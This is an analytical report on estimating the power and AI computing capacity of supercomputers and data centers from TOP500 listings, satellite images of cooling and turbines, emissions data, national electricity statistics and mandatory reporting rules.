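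The working group adopted the paper's recommendations on timing and sample size, so the 20% error doesn't apply to LineShine's figure. The largest remaining source of error in an honest Level 1 measurement is probably the meter. The rules permit a meter error of 5%, which can be a standard deviation instead of a hard limit, so an occasional error of 10% would be allowed. With an error of up to 10%, LineShine's actual draw could be anywhere from 38 to 46 MW. Dongarra gives 40–42 MW for the run, slightly below the listed figure.

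Operators sometimes derive power figures from other numbers, such as manufacturers' specifications, instead of measuring power. They did so for 233 of the 267 figures submitted for the Green500 in November 2014. Of the rest, 28 were Level 1 measurements and six were of higher quality.

Frontier's figure is much easier to check. TOP500's *Frontier* lists the power measurement as Level 2. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs the machine, has published the power readings and scripts behind its June 2023 submission as *OLCF Frontier Supercomputer 2023-04-29 HPL Power Data used for Top500/Green500 Submission*. The laboratory also has a small test system with the same kind of hardware, which TOP500's *Frontier TDS* lists at 309 kW, measured at Level 3. Scaling that up by the number of cores gives 23.2 MW for Frontier, 6% below its listed 24.6 MW. The difference could easily come from the larger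 machine's network or from different processor settings.

### Benchmark, maximum, idle and typical draw

A supercomputer's listed power is measured over a few hours of one demanding task, the Linpack benchmark, and the machine can draw more than that. The technical notes on El Capitan give a peak of 34.8 MW, 17% above its listed 29.7 MW. An inspector using the listed figure to judge whether the site's electrical equipment was too large for its declared computers would have to allow for this difference.

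Mixing the two kinds of figure distorts comparisons. A table in Dongarra's report gives 36 MW for El Capitan and 29 MW for Frontier, both well above their listed power, but 42 MW for LineShine, the same as in its Linpack run. By that table, LineShine uses 17% more power than El Capitan, while by the TOP500 figures it uses 42% more.

Benchmark power can also stay almost the same when the hardware changes. El Capitan had 11.04 million cores and drew 29.6 MW when TOP500 first listed it in November 2024. Its current entry lists 2.7% more cores and a 3.8% higher score, but only 0.4% more power. Any adjustment to the processors' settings could easily hide a small expansion like this one from someone monitoring only the power.

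Idle power is harder to find. Operators reporting at Levels 2 and 3 must measure it, but the public entries for El Capitan and Frontier list only power during the benchmark.

The list has no figures for typical use either, so outsiders need a machine's operating records to learn them. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) used such records to analyze the power use of more than 840,000 jobs on Summit, another American machine. If El Capitan resembled ordinary data centers, which average 60–80% of their capacity, it would average about 21–28 MW.

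### Why power does not reveal AI capacity

LineShine draws the most power and has the highest Linpack score, but it is not the fastest of these machines at the lower-precision arithmetic AI uses. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows machines to do most of the calculation at lower precision and then correct the answer. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the scores in the table. The last column divides each score by the machine's listed power.

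| Machine | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Gain over Linpack | HPL-MxP per MW of listed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.2× | 0.56 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 11.5× | 0.30 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 8.4× | 0.46 |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 3.6× | 0.19 |

El Capitan delivers about three times as much mixed-precision performance per megawatt as LineShine. The listed power comes from the Linpack run, and the machines may have drawn a different amount during HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because El Capitan would still be 2.6 times as efficient if it had drawn its full 34.8 MW while LineShine stayed at 42.2 MW.

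The difference arises because LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs) with built-in matrix units, while the three American machines also have GPUs, which gain more speed from lower precision. SoftBank's CHIE-4 had a lower-precision score 24.4 times its Linpack score, a ratio nearly seven times LineShine's.

The contrast with JUPITER Booster is just as large in H100e. Dongarra puts LineShine's theoretical 8-bit speed at about 40 × 10^18 operations per second, equal to 20,000 H100e. JUPITER Booster uses NVIDIA's Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a CPU with a GPU about as fast as an H100. TOP500 counts each superchip as 204 cores (72 in the CPU and 132 processing units in the GPU), so JUPITER Booster's 4,801,344 cores correspond to 23,536 superchips. It therefore has about 23,500 H100e, more than LineShine, but draws little more than a third of the power.

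An inspector who knew only that the Shenzhen center had 42.2 MW of IT power could badly overestimate its AI capacity, because the same power could run NVIDIA Rubin chips totaling about 104,000 H100e, five times LineShine's actual capacity.

LineShine also adds little to China's total AI computing capacity. Its 20,000 H100e is less than 1% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated for the end of 2025. Experts told Reuters that first place did not mean China had the world's fastest computer for AI (story carried by The Express Tribune, 2026).

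### Machines missing from the list

The TOP500 includes only machines with a submitted result, and most owners of AI clusters have little reason to spend hours running Linpack. Eagle is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to one of the large American cloud companies. Its power figure is missing, but counting cores as for JUPITER Booster gives 14,400 H100s, which have a rated IT power of about 21 MW. Actual draw would be closer to 16 MW if the machine behaved like the H100 servers that researchers have metered under heavy workloads.

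Eagle's score also shows how much computing capacity the list could be missing. Each of its H100s contributes about 39 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list scored 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so about 75 H100s would have been enough to make the list. At Eagle's rate, the 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 would score 7.8 exaFLOP/s, three and a half times as much as LineShine. A cluster that large would probably lose some efficiency, but it would still easily rank first.

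The list also misses most of the recent growth in computing. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the combined score of all 500 systems rose only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, and that only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. According to the article, the list's organizers said that growth had moved to AI data centers.

China's absences from the TOP500 are a different problem because they seem to result from government policy. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists 18 systems for China in November 2026, compared with 163 for the United States, and ranks China seventh. Chinese centers had stopped entering their leading machines years earlier. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates the last Linpack submission before LineShine to 2019. In James's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers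 with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026), Dongarra says Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit results.

Outsiders still learned about some of the missing machines, including Sunway OceanLight, which ranked first in June 2021 on the list by Pilz and colleagues. Outside experts widely believe it exceeded one exaFLOP/s on Linpack. That speed would put it near the top of the TOP500, but LineShine was the only large Chinese system anyone had reported by November 2026. OceanLight therefore still has no official Linpack score or power figure, five years after outsiders identified it.

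LineShine was easier to assess before its listing because its operator had started talking about it. The center presented the machine at a conference in April 2026. Development began in 2023, and the TOP500 entry gives 2025 as the installation year. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) describes early reports of a planned expansion to 92 cabinets with about 47,000 processors by mid-June. A speed of 2 exaFLOP/s was circulating at about the same time, but Jon Peddie Research treated it as an unverified claim.

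Both figures were nearly right. The June run used 45,360 processors and reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s. If the center installed all 47,000 processors, the run left out about 4% of the machine, and the full system could draw nearly 44 MW. But the accuracy of these figures is poor evidence that outsiders can assess a hidden supercomputer, because the outsiders in this case mostly repeated what the operator had disclosed.

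Estimating the machine's power from its speed alone would have been much harder. A 2-exaFLOP/s machine would draw 33 MW at El Capitan's efficiency, but about 330 MW at the efficiency of Sunway TaihuLight (about 6 billion FLOP/s per watt), the last Chinese machine to lead the list, in 2017. After years without new Chinese entries, an estimator would have had little evidence for choosing a value between those two.

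Scientific papers can provide better evidence, because researchers usually report how much of a machine they used. Dongarra describes a drug-discovery project that ran on 20,480 LineShine nodes, 90% as many as the Linpack run used. Anyone who read about that project could have set a fairly tight lower limit on the machine's size without a TOP500 entry. This method works for scientific computers whose users want to publish, but there might be no such papers about a machine reserved for secret military work.

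## Can a facility's power be estimated from outside?

Few owners of AI data centers publish measured power figures like those on the TOP500, so outsiders have to estimate power from what they can see around the buildings. Cooling equipment is the most useful evidence. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building whose servers draw 100 MW has to remove about 100 MW of heat. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

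### From a satellite image to megawatts

Analysts first have to find the site, usually starting from a news report, a permit or a company announcement. If Epoch AI knows only the county, it searches free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose 10-meter pixels are sharp enough to show newly cleared land. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for a large clearing and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. A large, flat-roofed building with trucks around it but no cooling units, generators or substation is probably a warehouse.

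The second step is to identify the type of cooling, which requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top, and air-cooled condensers form big arrays of fans but evaporate no water. Confusing them can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

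Next, the analyst counts the cooling units and their fans, measures the fans, and converts the result into heat removed. Epoch AI does the conversion with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

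The last step is to get from heat removed to IT power:

IT power = heat removed per unit × (number of units − spare units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat that the cooling system also removes from power supplies and lighting. Operators usually install spare cooling units so they can repair one without shutting down servers. If one of the seven Omaha towers were a spare, the usable capacity would be 180 MW. Epoch AI's published formula has no separate term for spares, so any allowance for them has to come from the overhead or from adjustments to the model.

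### How accurate is the cooling model?

The specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, because it depends on operating conditions that satellite images don't show. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right. For one of these, Omaha, a permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By standard conversions that equals 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it.

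These tests are weaker than they sound. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Some of the reference values are estimates, such as IT power worked out from a chip count. The Omaha permit can be used to check only the step from fans to cooling capacity, not the building's electricity use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power for the whole site, but that figure relies partly on the same cooling model.

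Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, is a better test because SpaceX's stock market filing gives power figures for it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing implies at least 830 MW by June 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment and estimates 946 MW of IT power. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW, which is 10% less. If the company's figure already included the other equipment, the cooling estimate would be 2% too high. The error is small either way, but Epoch AI knew the company's figures when it made the comparison.

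The method can also refute a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Even if every cooling unit had removed twice as much heat as the model predicted, the total would have been only 700 MW.

The older Colossus site isn't really a test of the cooling model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 MW of IT power, which is consistent with the figure of more than 300 MW announced by Anthropic, which rents the site. However, the 340 MW appears to come from the known chips: about 278 MW for 200,000 H100s and H200s, and 62 MW for 30,000 B200s. The estimates based on cooling ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite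 Imagery*. That range includes the right answer but is too wide to show whether, say, a third of the site was undeclared.

Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the plausible range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, drawn from company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

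### Huawei's Horinger campus

The method matters more in China, where companies disclose less. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest AI data centers.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings that can be told apart only by their cooling. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the roof next to it had no visible cooling. Buildings in the South zone had far more cooling. Modern AI servers tend to have over ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably held no powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

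They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades had moved in between. Cars were parked outside one of the buildings. These signs are good evidence that the cooling was on, but they give little information about how heavily the servers were used.

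Epoch AI's directory gives 170 MW for the same campus, and two adjustments explain the difference from 286 MW. First, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW. Second, Epoch AI leaves out one building that had shown no signs of operation and that it expected to start in late December 2026.

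| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| Running in November 2026 | | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| All four | | 216 MW | 104,000 |

The 76% figure is a weak point because it describes a whole district, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If all the racks in the three running buildings were full, those buildings would have 224 MW and about 107,000 H100e.

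Satellite images can't identify the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from sales. They assumed Huawei fills a building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000. The estimate is plausible for a flagship site, since the 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March.

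Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but 18% of its IT power. Dividing power by capacity gives

Horinger: 170 MW ÷ 81,000 = 2.1 kW per H100e

Colossus 2: 946 MW ÷ 1,112,000 = 0.85 kW per H100e

Huawei therefore needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same 8-bit arithmetic. Each 910C at Horinger takes about 1.5 kW, including its share of the other equipment. An H100 needs about as much, but the 910C is only three quarters as fast. The B200, one of the two chips at Colossus 2, does much more arithmetic per watt than an H100.

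One reason is manufacturing. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5–7 nm-class processes, which are behind those NVIDIA can use. Another is the system around the chip. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system that links its 910Cs entirely by optical cable, with 14 transceivers per chip, and puts its performance per watt at 2.6 times lower than that of NVIDIA's GB200 system. This is close to the 2.5 derived here, but the match is not strong confirmation because Epoch AI may have used similar hardware specifications.

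The ratio varies even within Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 221 MW and 123,000 H100e for another site in Inner Mongolia, thought to use only 910Cs. That is 1.8 kW per H100e, about 14% less than at Horinger. Horinger's 910Bs explain little of the gap, and the rest probably reflects different assumptions about the same hardware. For a sixth Horinger building, due in 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, the directory's projection is 37,000 H100e from 135 MW, or 3.6 kW each. An inspector who used the 2.1 kW figure there would overestimate the building's capacity by about 70%.

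The 90% interval for Horinger's computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, roughly a factor of two either way. Epoch AI gives an error factor of 1.4 for 80% of its power estimates, which corresponds to about 1.5 for a 90% interval. The cooling model would therefore explain about 40% of the variance in the capacity estimate, and the rest would come from uncertainty about occupancy and chips. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only 13% of Colossus 2's capacity, so we can safely conclude that it is much smaller.

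### What images can establish

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit known for tracking nuclear weapons, compared ordinary satellite images with company statements at two sites. One was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before was consistent with this. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but its schedule also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase.

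The study found that images are good for tracking construction. They can also identify large outdoor equipment and support a broad estimate of power capacity, but they cannot show chips, racks or fan speed. Images of unfinished foundations may show where rows of racks are planned, but the roof soon hides this. According to the study, ordinary images are also unlikely to find data centers without a lead, or to pick out small ones inside existing buildings.

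According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to following a finished site because so little changes outside. Horinger is a partial exception, since its moving fans and water vapor helped date the start of operation. The author had worked on Epoch AI's directory and leaves the power calculations to Epoch AI, so the study isn't an independent test of the cooling model.

### Substations, generators and permits

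A site's electrical equipment gives a second estimate of its power. At the first Colossus site, the local utility published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as big as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that its capacity was also 150 MW. This matched the additional 150 MW that the utility had announced for the site. The inference worked well because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation next door, and an estimate based only on the size of the concrete lot would have been much rougher.

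Grid equipment can also make power seem available earlier than it is. Epoch AI judged that the third substation looked complete in September 2025 but did not yet seem connected to the building. An image from February 2026 showed the cables in place. Substations are hard to recognize in some countries. Chinese operators often put them inside buildings, and operators in hot countries may do the same. Transmission lines leading to the site can help identify a substation, though the last stretch may run underground.

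Backup generators are easier to count, and air-quality permits often list how many there are and the rating of each, because diesel engines pollute. Owners have often installed enough to carry the site's peak load. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers, where backup capacity can be far below peak load. An estimate based on generators alone would then be much too low.

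Permits can include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of new loads sometimes add details. These documents are among the best sources on an owner's plans, but they may not describe what it has built. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Many local governments outside the United States publish no comparable records, and inspectors may need them most in those places.

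### Gas turbines and their exhaust

Some AI companies now build their own gas power plants, which are easy to see in aerial and satellite images. Campaigners used aerial photographs to count 35 turbines at the first Colossus site in April 2025, when it had permits for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

The turbine count at Colossus 2 kept changing. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that campaigners who sued in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports 69 by August, with a combined rating of 1,771 MW. The turbines are about 1.5 km from the data center, across the state line in Mississippi, so an analyst who studied only the building's surroundings could miss its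 entire power supply.

The turbines' combined rating was nearly twice the 946 MW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses explain part of the gap, and some turbines may have been spares or newly delivered and not yet in use. Gauld and colleagues measured the turbines' pollution and found evidence that some were idle. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. A single image is too noisy, so they rotated each one to line up the wind direction, averaged two weeks of images and subtracted the city's usual pollution. They calibrated the method on seven power plants with meters in their smokestacks, where its estimates had been too low by a factor of 1.78.

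The plume first became detectable in December 2025, at about 530 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour, and reached about 1,250 kg per hour in August 2026. Emissions rose later than installed capacity, which suggests that the company ran only some of the turbines for a while, something a turbine count can't show.

Converting the emissions into megawatts would require knowing how much the turbines emit per kilowatt-hour. Gauld and colleagues got their figure of 0.93 grams by dividing emissions by the installed capacity of turbines without pollution controls, as if all of those had run constantly, so using it to estimate how many ran would be circular. The method also depends on exhaust that is high in nitrogen oxides. In late July, only 14 of the 69 turbines had equipment to remove these gases. The 41 permanent turbines in the company's permit would all have it and would emit about 47 kg per hour,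 too little for this method to detect. A state could therefore hide a gas plant from such instruments by following ordinary pollution rules.

### Thermal images

Thermal infrared cameras record surface temperatures, so they can help show whether equipment is in use, which an ordinary photograph of a finished building does not show. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company with its own thermal satellites, released an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels (SatVu, 2025). *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the company said the image showed which cooling systems and substations were under load.

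Free thermal images are much coarser than SatVu's. Landsat provides 100-meter pixels every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities. Each pixel covers about 800 times the area of a SatVu pixel and would blend chillers with roofs and parking lots. The images are also too infrequent for a test proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which looks for buildings whose temperature barely changes over the day because their chips run constantly.

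Surface temperature alone isn't enough to determine a facility's power draw, because cooling towers release much of their heat in water vapor, and wind and sunshine affect how warm a surface looks. Estimating megawatts would require calibrating thermal images against sites with metered power, as Gauld and colleagues did for exhaust. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research and notes that SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026. Heat alone also can't identify AI work, since bitcoin mines look hot too.

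### Which errors inflate an estimate, and which shrink it?

| Error | Effect on estimated AI power | Size or example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spare cooling units as needed | Too high | 17% if one tower in seven is a spare |
| Treating finished buildings as full | Too high | 32% if racks are 76% full |
| Counting cooling that serves other servers or neighbors | Too high | Depends on their share |
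| Counting old and new cooling together | Too high | Up to double during a replacement |
| Mistaking condensers for cooling towers | Too high | 1.5 GW at Fairwater |
| Missing indoor or unfamiliar cooling | Too low | Could miss the whole building |
| Using an image that predates new equipment | Too low | Colossus 2 roughly doubled in two months |
| Counting substations but not on-site generation | Too low | Could miss all the power at Colossus 2 |

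Finished but empty buildings are a particular worry in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that reports keep citing high vacancy rates there, but they call it lazy to assume that the country's data centers are empty. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, so national figures help little in judging a single site. At the VNET campus, Epoch AI assumed that each building started operating three months after its structure was complete. If the owner was still waiting for chips then, the true power figure for that building would have been zero.

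Mixed use is harder to correct for, because a server running a shopping website gives off the same kind of heat as one training a model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Dense cooling can help identify AI servers, as at Horinger, but only if they are in separate buildings from other servers. Cottier and Bye think Horinger itself probably serves a variety of users. When several buildings share one cooling plant, an analyst can estimate the total power but has to guess how to divide it.

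Cooling can also change while a site is running. In September 2025, air-cooled chillers were being removed from the first Colossus site and large cooling towers were being installed. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's power from 340 to 268 MW during the change, though the chips may have stayed the same, and restored it in November, when it expected the third substation to be supplying power.

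Unfamiliar designs cause the errors that are hardest to bound. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, but in September 2026 Huawei introduced another unfamiliar design, which stacks the equipment vertically. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Debuts World's First 3D Data Center Architecture* describes cooling in the bottom layer, servers and power supply above it, and backup power at the top. The heat would still have to leave the building somewhere, but an analyst looking straight down at the roof might see only the backup power.

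## What do national electricity figures add?

Inspectors might look for undeclared data centers in national electricity figures, because a site needs electricity even if outsiders can miss it due to its unfamiliar design. But most countries don't meter their data centers as a group, so researchers estimate the total, either by multiplying equipment shipments by the power each device uses or by adding up individual facilities. Analysts give these figures in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million megawatt-hours.

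### Multiplying shipments by power

For the United States, the main shipment-based estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, begin with market researchers' counts of the servers and AI chips shipped each year. They assume that servers with AI chips last five years on average, which gives the number in use. They then estimate each server's average power:

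average power = busy power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization here means how hard the server works over the whole year, as a share of its maximum. Finally, they add storage and networking equipment and multiply by PUE, which they put at 1.45 for all US data centers and 1.145 for those with AI equipment.

The result is 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity use, with no range given. The forecast is for growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to 234 and then 302 TWh. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The ends of that range assume that every uncertain input errs in the same direction, so it is probably wider than a 90% interval would be.

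The weakest inputs are server utilization and idle power. Smith and colleagues assume that servers running finished models will reach 20% utilization by 2030 and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them idle power could be as high as 50%, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported the 20% figure.

Suppose a busy server draws 76% of its rated power, the highest average in the H100 measurements described earlier. If it is busy 20% of the time and draws 20% of its rated power when idle, it averages 31% over the year. If both figures are 30%, it averages 44% and uses 40% more electricity. Smith and colleagues make this change in one of their scenarios for 2030, and it adds 133 TWh to the national total without adding any servers. Even an exact national electricity figure would therefore leave a lot of doubt about how much hardware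 a country had.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, also bases its estimates on server shipments. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts world data center electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's earlier *Energy demand from AI* projected that use would grow by 240 TWh (130%) in the United States and 175 TWh (about 170%) in China between 2024 and 2030. Those figures imply that in 2024 the United States used about 185 TWh and China about 100 TWh, leaving roughly 130 TWh of the world total for Europe and everyone else.

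The two American figures for 2024 are within 4% of each other, but this is weak confirmation because the methods are so similar. The 2030 estimates differ much more, at about 430 TWh from the IEA and 649 TWh from the laboratory, mostly because they use different shipment forecasts.

### Adding up facilities

SemiAnalysis estimates capacity by counting buildings. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues reported that the firm's new Chinese database covered more than 1,000 sites run by over 60 operators and totaled over 24 GW of capacity. The firm's figure for the United States is 56 GW at the end of 2026. The table compares SemiAnalysis's figures with the shipment-based estimates, and the world capacity is the sum of the firm's five regional figures.

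| | Electricity use, from shipments | Average draw | Capacity, from facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 TWh in 2025 | 55 GW | about 111 GW |
| United States | 234 TWh in 2025 | 27 GW | 56 GW |
| China | about 100 TWh in 2024 | 12 GW | over 24 GW |
| Europe | under 130 TWh in 2024 | under 15 GW | about 14 GW, including the Middle East and Africa |

Researchers can also estimate electricity use site by site. A Harvard-led study of 403 American "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies use, found that they used 82 TWh in the 12 months from May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). That is about 40% of what the laboratory's figures imply for all data centers in those months. The gap is plausible because the study left out smaller sites, but it means that even a list of 403 large facilities would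 miss most of the electricity data centers use.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. If American data centers use 302 TWh in 2026, their average draw is 34 GW, or 62% of the 56 GW that SemiAnalysis counts. If the 56 GW covers only IT power, the comparable draw is about 24 GW, or 43%. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of the capacity they request from the grid, though they warn that this share is poorly documented. At that share, the same data centers would have 69 GW of grid connections, so 34, 56 and 69 GW could all be correct figures for the same country and year.

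Empty space accounts for part of the gap between capacity and use. The IEA notes that owners fill data centers gradually. A landlord may also have leased a hall to a tenant whose servers haven't arrived. Everlyn and colleagues say that developers in China built for many small customers, which left the country with high vacancy but a shortage of space for AI.

The IEA and SemiAnalysis figures for China don't agree well. On the IEA's projected path, China would use about 140 TWh in 2026, an average of 16 GW. That is two thirds of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW, a higher share than in the United States despite China's vacant halls. The IEA's projection may be too high, or SemiAnalysis may be missing some smaller operators.

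Counting planned projects can inflate a total much more than counting vacant capacity does. SemiAnalysis leaves out about 20 GW of Chinese projects with scheduled dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including them would roughly triple its count, from 24 to 74 GW. A threefold difference would explain much of the fifteenfold spread in published estimates for China but leave a factor of five unexplained.

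Most data centers also do a lot of work that isn't AI. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) expects electricity use to triple between 2025 and 2030 at AI-optimized data centers and to grow by 40% at conventional ones. If those rates take the total from 485 to 950 TWh, AI-optimized data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35% of the total. Their average draw would have been 19 GW, nearly as much as all the AI chips sold by late 2025 would have needed at full load. Many of those chips weren't running for most of the year, so the IEA's category probably includes a lot of ordinary servers in the same buildings.

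The share of data center capacity used for AI also differs by country. China has 22% of the world's data center capacity by SemiAnalysis's count, but only about 10% of its AI computing capacity. The United States has 50% of data center capacity and 72% of AI computing capacity. Using total data center power as a stand-in for AI would therefore overestimate China's share by about a factor of two.

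Shipment data can also assign chips to the wrong country. Smith and colleagues assign all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, to the United States, although Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands. No data show how many are abroad.

Cryptocurrency mining causes another mismatch. *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) quotes an older IEA estimate of 460 TWh for data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies in 2022, while the agency's recent figures imply only about 415 TWh in 2024. Data centers didn't shrink in between, so the newer figures probably exclude mining. The Berkeley estimates also exclude it.

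### What owners have to report

Compulsory reporting could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. In the European Union, operators must report on every data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists the site's name, location, owner and type among the required information. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, by the European industry association EUDCA, also lists energy, IT equipment and data traffic, and gives May 15 as the yearly deadline.

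The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) keeps data on individual sites confidential, so the public sees only national and EU-wide totals. The underlying directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, the sites an inspector might most want to see.

In the first round, which covered 2023, about 770 sites reported, or 36% of those eligible, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. More than 1,300 did not. Many operators were probably still waiting for the ID numbers they needed, which governments were slow to issue. Most governments also did not enforce the deadline, the Uptime Institute reported. A missing report was therefore not evidence of concealment.

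Some operators can't answer all the questions. Colocation companies rent space to customers who bring their own servers, and EUDCA objected that the companies have no access to data on that equipment. They can report how much electricity a hall uses without knowing which chips are inside.

The United States is only starting to collect such data. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one site. The agency told senators that it planned to finish the pilots by September 30 and then conduct a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

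On November 27, EIA proposed an annual national survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and would publish only aggregates. The notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilot surveys, so their response rate is unknown. The confidentiality law that covers the survey restricts the answers to statistical use, so inspectors would probably need new legislation to see them.

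Utilities may be a better source, because they meter their customers and don't have to rely on what a data center's owner declares. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a newly approved federal requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a registry of large loads. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring EIA to add computing sites to an existing survey form.

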